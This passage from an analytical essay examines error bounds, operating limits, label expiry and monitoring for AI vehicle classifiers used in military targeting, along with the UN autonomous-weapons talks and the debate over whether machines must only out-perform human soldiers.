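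CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. A House version of the annual defence bill would also narrow this gap by requiring guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### The UN talks

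No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

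The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting treaty negotiations, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. A reviewer will therefore probably have to rely on existing law and national policy for at least two years.

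### The verdict on the town

| Claim | Assumption | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the desert, the false-positive rate is at most 1.45% | The test vehicles are independent and typical of desert traffic | 20 flags among 2,000 civilian vehicles | Accept, if the 2,000 images show 2,000 different vehicles |
| The same limit holds in the town | Civilian vehicles look the same there | No test vehicle stood under a tree, and radar classifiers lost most of their accuracy in new scenes | Reject |
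| Overall error in the town is at most 2.4% | At most 1 vehicle in 200 is military | 44 flags among 3,000 town images | Accept, but it doesn't limit the civilian share of flags |
| Most flags in the town are right | Military vehicles are common enough | At least 55% of flags are wrong if 1 vehicle in 200 is military | Reject |
| Operators will catch the wrong flags | They judge half-hidden vehicles well in ten seconds | None | Unproven |
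| Army-style lorries are military | Nobody else drives them | A relief agency may own a dozen | Reject until someone checks ownership |

On this evidence, the commander should not treat a flag as grounds for attack anywhere in the town. The classifier might still help choose which vehicles to examine with a second sensor. That use also needs testing, because people may trust the flag more than what the second sensor shows.

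### Limits on place, time, angle and object

The commander could instead propose a narrower use that stays within the tested conditions.

| Condition | Limit for the desert classifier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Open ground outside the town, away from mapped tree cover | The desert test had no half-hidden vehicles |
| Time | Tested hours, excluding dusk | In the earlier example, dusk produced 15 of the 20 false flags |
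| Sensor angle | Within a few degrees of a tested angle | Shaya's radar networks lost about 29 points at a gap of 15° |
| Object type | Types with reference images near that angle, and no lorries | The relief agency's lorries look like the army's |

Software can enforce the first three limits with a map, a clock and the camera's recorded angle, and withhold any flag outside them. These checks are more reliable than using the classifier to detect unfamiliar images. The limit on object type is weaker, because the system has to recognise a lorry before it can exclude it. The limits should also exclude untested combinations, such as steep angles in the morning if testers used those angles only at noon.

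These restrictions make the desert error rates relevant again, but the flags may still be unreliable. Without the dusk images, the classifier flagged 5 of 1,900 civilian vehicles (0.26%), with an exact upper confidence bound of about 0.55%. The testers chose the dusk restriction after seeing the results, so they should confirm it with new vehicles. If 1 vehicle in 200 on the open road is military and the miss rate is still 5%, about 36% of flagged vehicles are civilian, or 54% at the upper bound.

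To bring that share down to 10% at the upper limit, about 1 vehicle in 20 would have to be military. A road that civilians have stopped using might meet this condition, but a market road wouldn't. The commander also needs to set a limit on the mix of traffic, and someone has to count the traffic before each period of use.

Trumbull also relies on limits in his hypothetical example of a drone that is meant to attack armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for a target. Flying it only at night, and never within 500 feet of a school, would greatly reduce the danger to children. These limits reduce how many buses the drone meets and how many children are on board, not the chance that it misidentifies a bus. At the one-in-ten rate, it would attack four buses on average if 40 crossed its area by day, and 0.1 if one stood outside the excluded zones at night. But if testers measured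 that rate by day, they would need to measure it again at night, because the change is a distribution shift.

### Expiry dates for stored labels

As the outdated entry reportedly behind the Minab strike illustrates, a stored label can become wrong without any change in the record. The force should therefore give each label an expiry date. If a share a of listed buildings passes into civilian use each year, and the force accepts at most a share q of outdated labels among its oldest entries, the maximum age in years is

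t = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − a)

For a = 1% and q = 0.5%, this is six months. The limit for phones must be much shorter. If 2% of militants' phones change hands each week, the limit for the same q is less than two days.

Analysts can estimate a by rechecking a random sample of entries. Suppose they recheck 300 entries a year after the last check and find that three buildings have become civilian. The estimate is 1%, but the exact upper limit is about 2.6%, and using that limit would shorten the expiry period from six months to about ten weeks. War may shorten it further, since displaced families often move into empty buildings.

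The date on a building's label has to be when somebody last confirmed the building's use from new evidence. If an analyst only corrects the spelling in a ten-year-old entry, the date should not change. Once a label expires, the system should stop treating the building as a target until someone has checked its use again.

### Monitoring without verified outcomes

Conditions can change after approval even if the commander respects every limit. The easiest checks don't require labels. The force can compare new images with those from the approved period, or count how many vehicles the classifier flags. If the classifier normally flags 1.5% of vehicles, it should flag about 45 in a daily sample of 3,000. Provided the vehicles are independent, chance alone would seldom take the count below 25 or above 65, so a count outside that range is a reason to investigate.

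An alarm of this kind detects a change in the traffic or the images, which may or may not mean more errors. An army column would raise the number of flags even if every new flag were correct. If the army instead sold its lorries to the relief agency and left, the lorries would produce as many flags as before, but the flags would now be wrong. More sensitive alarms, such as the critic that Marchant and colleagues tested on medical records, can't detect this either if they use only the images.

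### Monitoring with verified outcomes

To estimate the false-positive rate, the force has to pick civilian vehicles at random, whether or not the classifier flagged them, and count how many were flagged. A classifier can easily pass a small check. If the true false-positive rate is 5%, a random sample of 20 civilian vehicles will contain no false positives 36% of the time, because 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

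Stopping at the first error isn't a good rule for small checks, because an acceptable classifier will often fail it. The table compares three rules for a classifier approved at a 1% error rate.

| Civilian vehicles checked | Stop if the classifier flags | Chance of stopping if the rate is still 1% | Chance of stopping if it has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 or more | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
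| 300 | 7 or more | 3% | 99% |

The reviewer should set the rule before use begins and name someone outside the commander's staff who can suspend the system. Otherwise, a commander in the middle of an operation can find reasons to dismiss three errors.

Errors also accumulate while the force waits for labels. If 20,000 vehicles pass through the town each day and the false-positive rate rises to 5%, the classifier produces almost 7,000 wrong flags during a week's wait. To shorten the wait, the force could drive vehicles of known ownership past the sensors, with weapons disconnected and without telling the operators. This would test the classifier only on the types of vehicle the force thought to include, so the force would still need to check real traffic at random.

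Investigating strikes is essential for other reasons, but it's a poor substitute for these checks because it leaves out the vehicles that operators rejected. If the developers retrain the model in response to an alarm, the new version needs its own tests.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

The available account of the changes is second-hand. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

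These changes address the right problem, but Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless a person corrects the outdated entry there, another planner who uses different software may still receive it.

The account gives no figures for how many outdated entries the new checks find. Central Command could measure this by running the checks on a list that mixes current targets with buildings known to have changed use, then counting how many of those buildings the system catches and how many valid entries it questions. If it questions too many, analysts may start to dismiss its warnings. Adding another human approval might not solve the problem either. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled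 decisions.

### Fewer errors than people, or no use without a bound

Some supporters of autonomous weapons think a machine need only make fewer errors than people would in the same conditions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin is probably the best-known advocate of this view. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and may fire early to protect themselves, while a machine can take the risk of waiting. The law doesn't require perfection from soldiers either. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, a force that refuses to use it without proof of a strict error bound is accepting avoidable deaths.

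Opponents argue that if nobody can bound a weapon's errors in advance, nobody should use it. A commander who doesn't know how often it will hit civilians can't weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, or decide which precautions are adequate. Copies of one model also share its mistakes. If the model misidentifies a bakery's vans, every drone that carries it will do the same, whereas a hundred soldiers would probably not all make that mistake.

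The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and its working paper (ICRC, 2026) discusses what a binding treaty should include. The ICRC also wants limits on how long, where and on what scale forces use other autonomous weapons. Its case for human control rests only partly on error rates, so better test results wouldn't fully answer it.

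A problem for the strict rule is that nobody has a proven bound on soldiers' errors in an unfamiliar town either. Its supporters can reply that a soldier may notice something odd and ask about it, but they need evidence for this too. They also need to say which error they want bounded and how tightly, because the 2.4% limit on overall error in the town, for example, gives drivers there almost no protection.

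The comparison with people needs at least as much evidence. The Pentagon figures on Maven that Bloomberg published favoured human analysts, but they are old, and one average can't settle the question for a particular town. A fair test would need several things:

- People and the machine label the same vehicles, in the field environment, with the time and information each would really have.
- The correct labels come from a source independent of both, such as ownership records.
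- Testers compare miss rates as well as false-positive rates, because either side can avoid false flags by flagging less.
- The test includes people working with the machine's help, if that is the realistic alternative.

Suppose people wrongly flag 2% of half-hidden civilian vehicles and the machine 1%, and their errors are independent. Only the vehicles that one gets wrong and the other gets right help show which makes fewer errors, and these are about 3% of the total. The testers would need roughly 1,800 civilian vehicles for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the machine errs less.

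Even then, a lower error rate may not mean less harm. If people can examine 2,000 vehicles a day, they wrongly flag about 40. If the machine examines 20,000, it wrongly flags about 199, five times as many, although its error rate is half theirs. The comparison should therefore count civilians harmed for the same military result. The force also shouldn't measure people's error rate at ten seconds per vehicle if they are that rushed only because the machine sends them so many vehicles.

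The two sides would need much of the same data. If the machine flagged 18 of the 1,800 half-hidden civilian vehicles, the exact upper limit on its false-positive rate for such vehicles would be about 1.5%, so a test designed to compare the machine with people would also provide a bound. If nobody can label those vehicles before the classifier goes into use, its supporters can't show that it makes fewer errors on them than people do.
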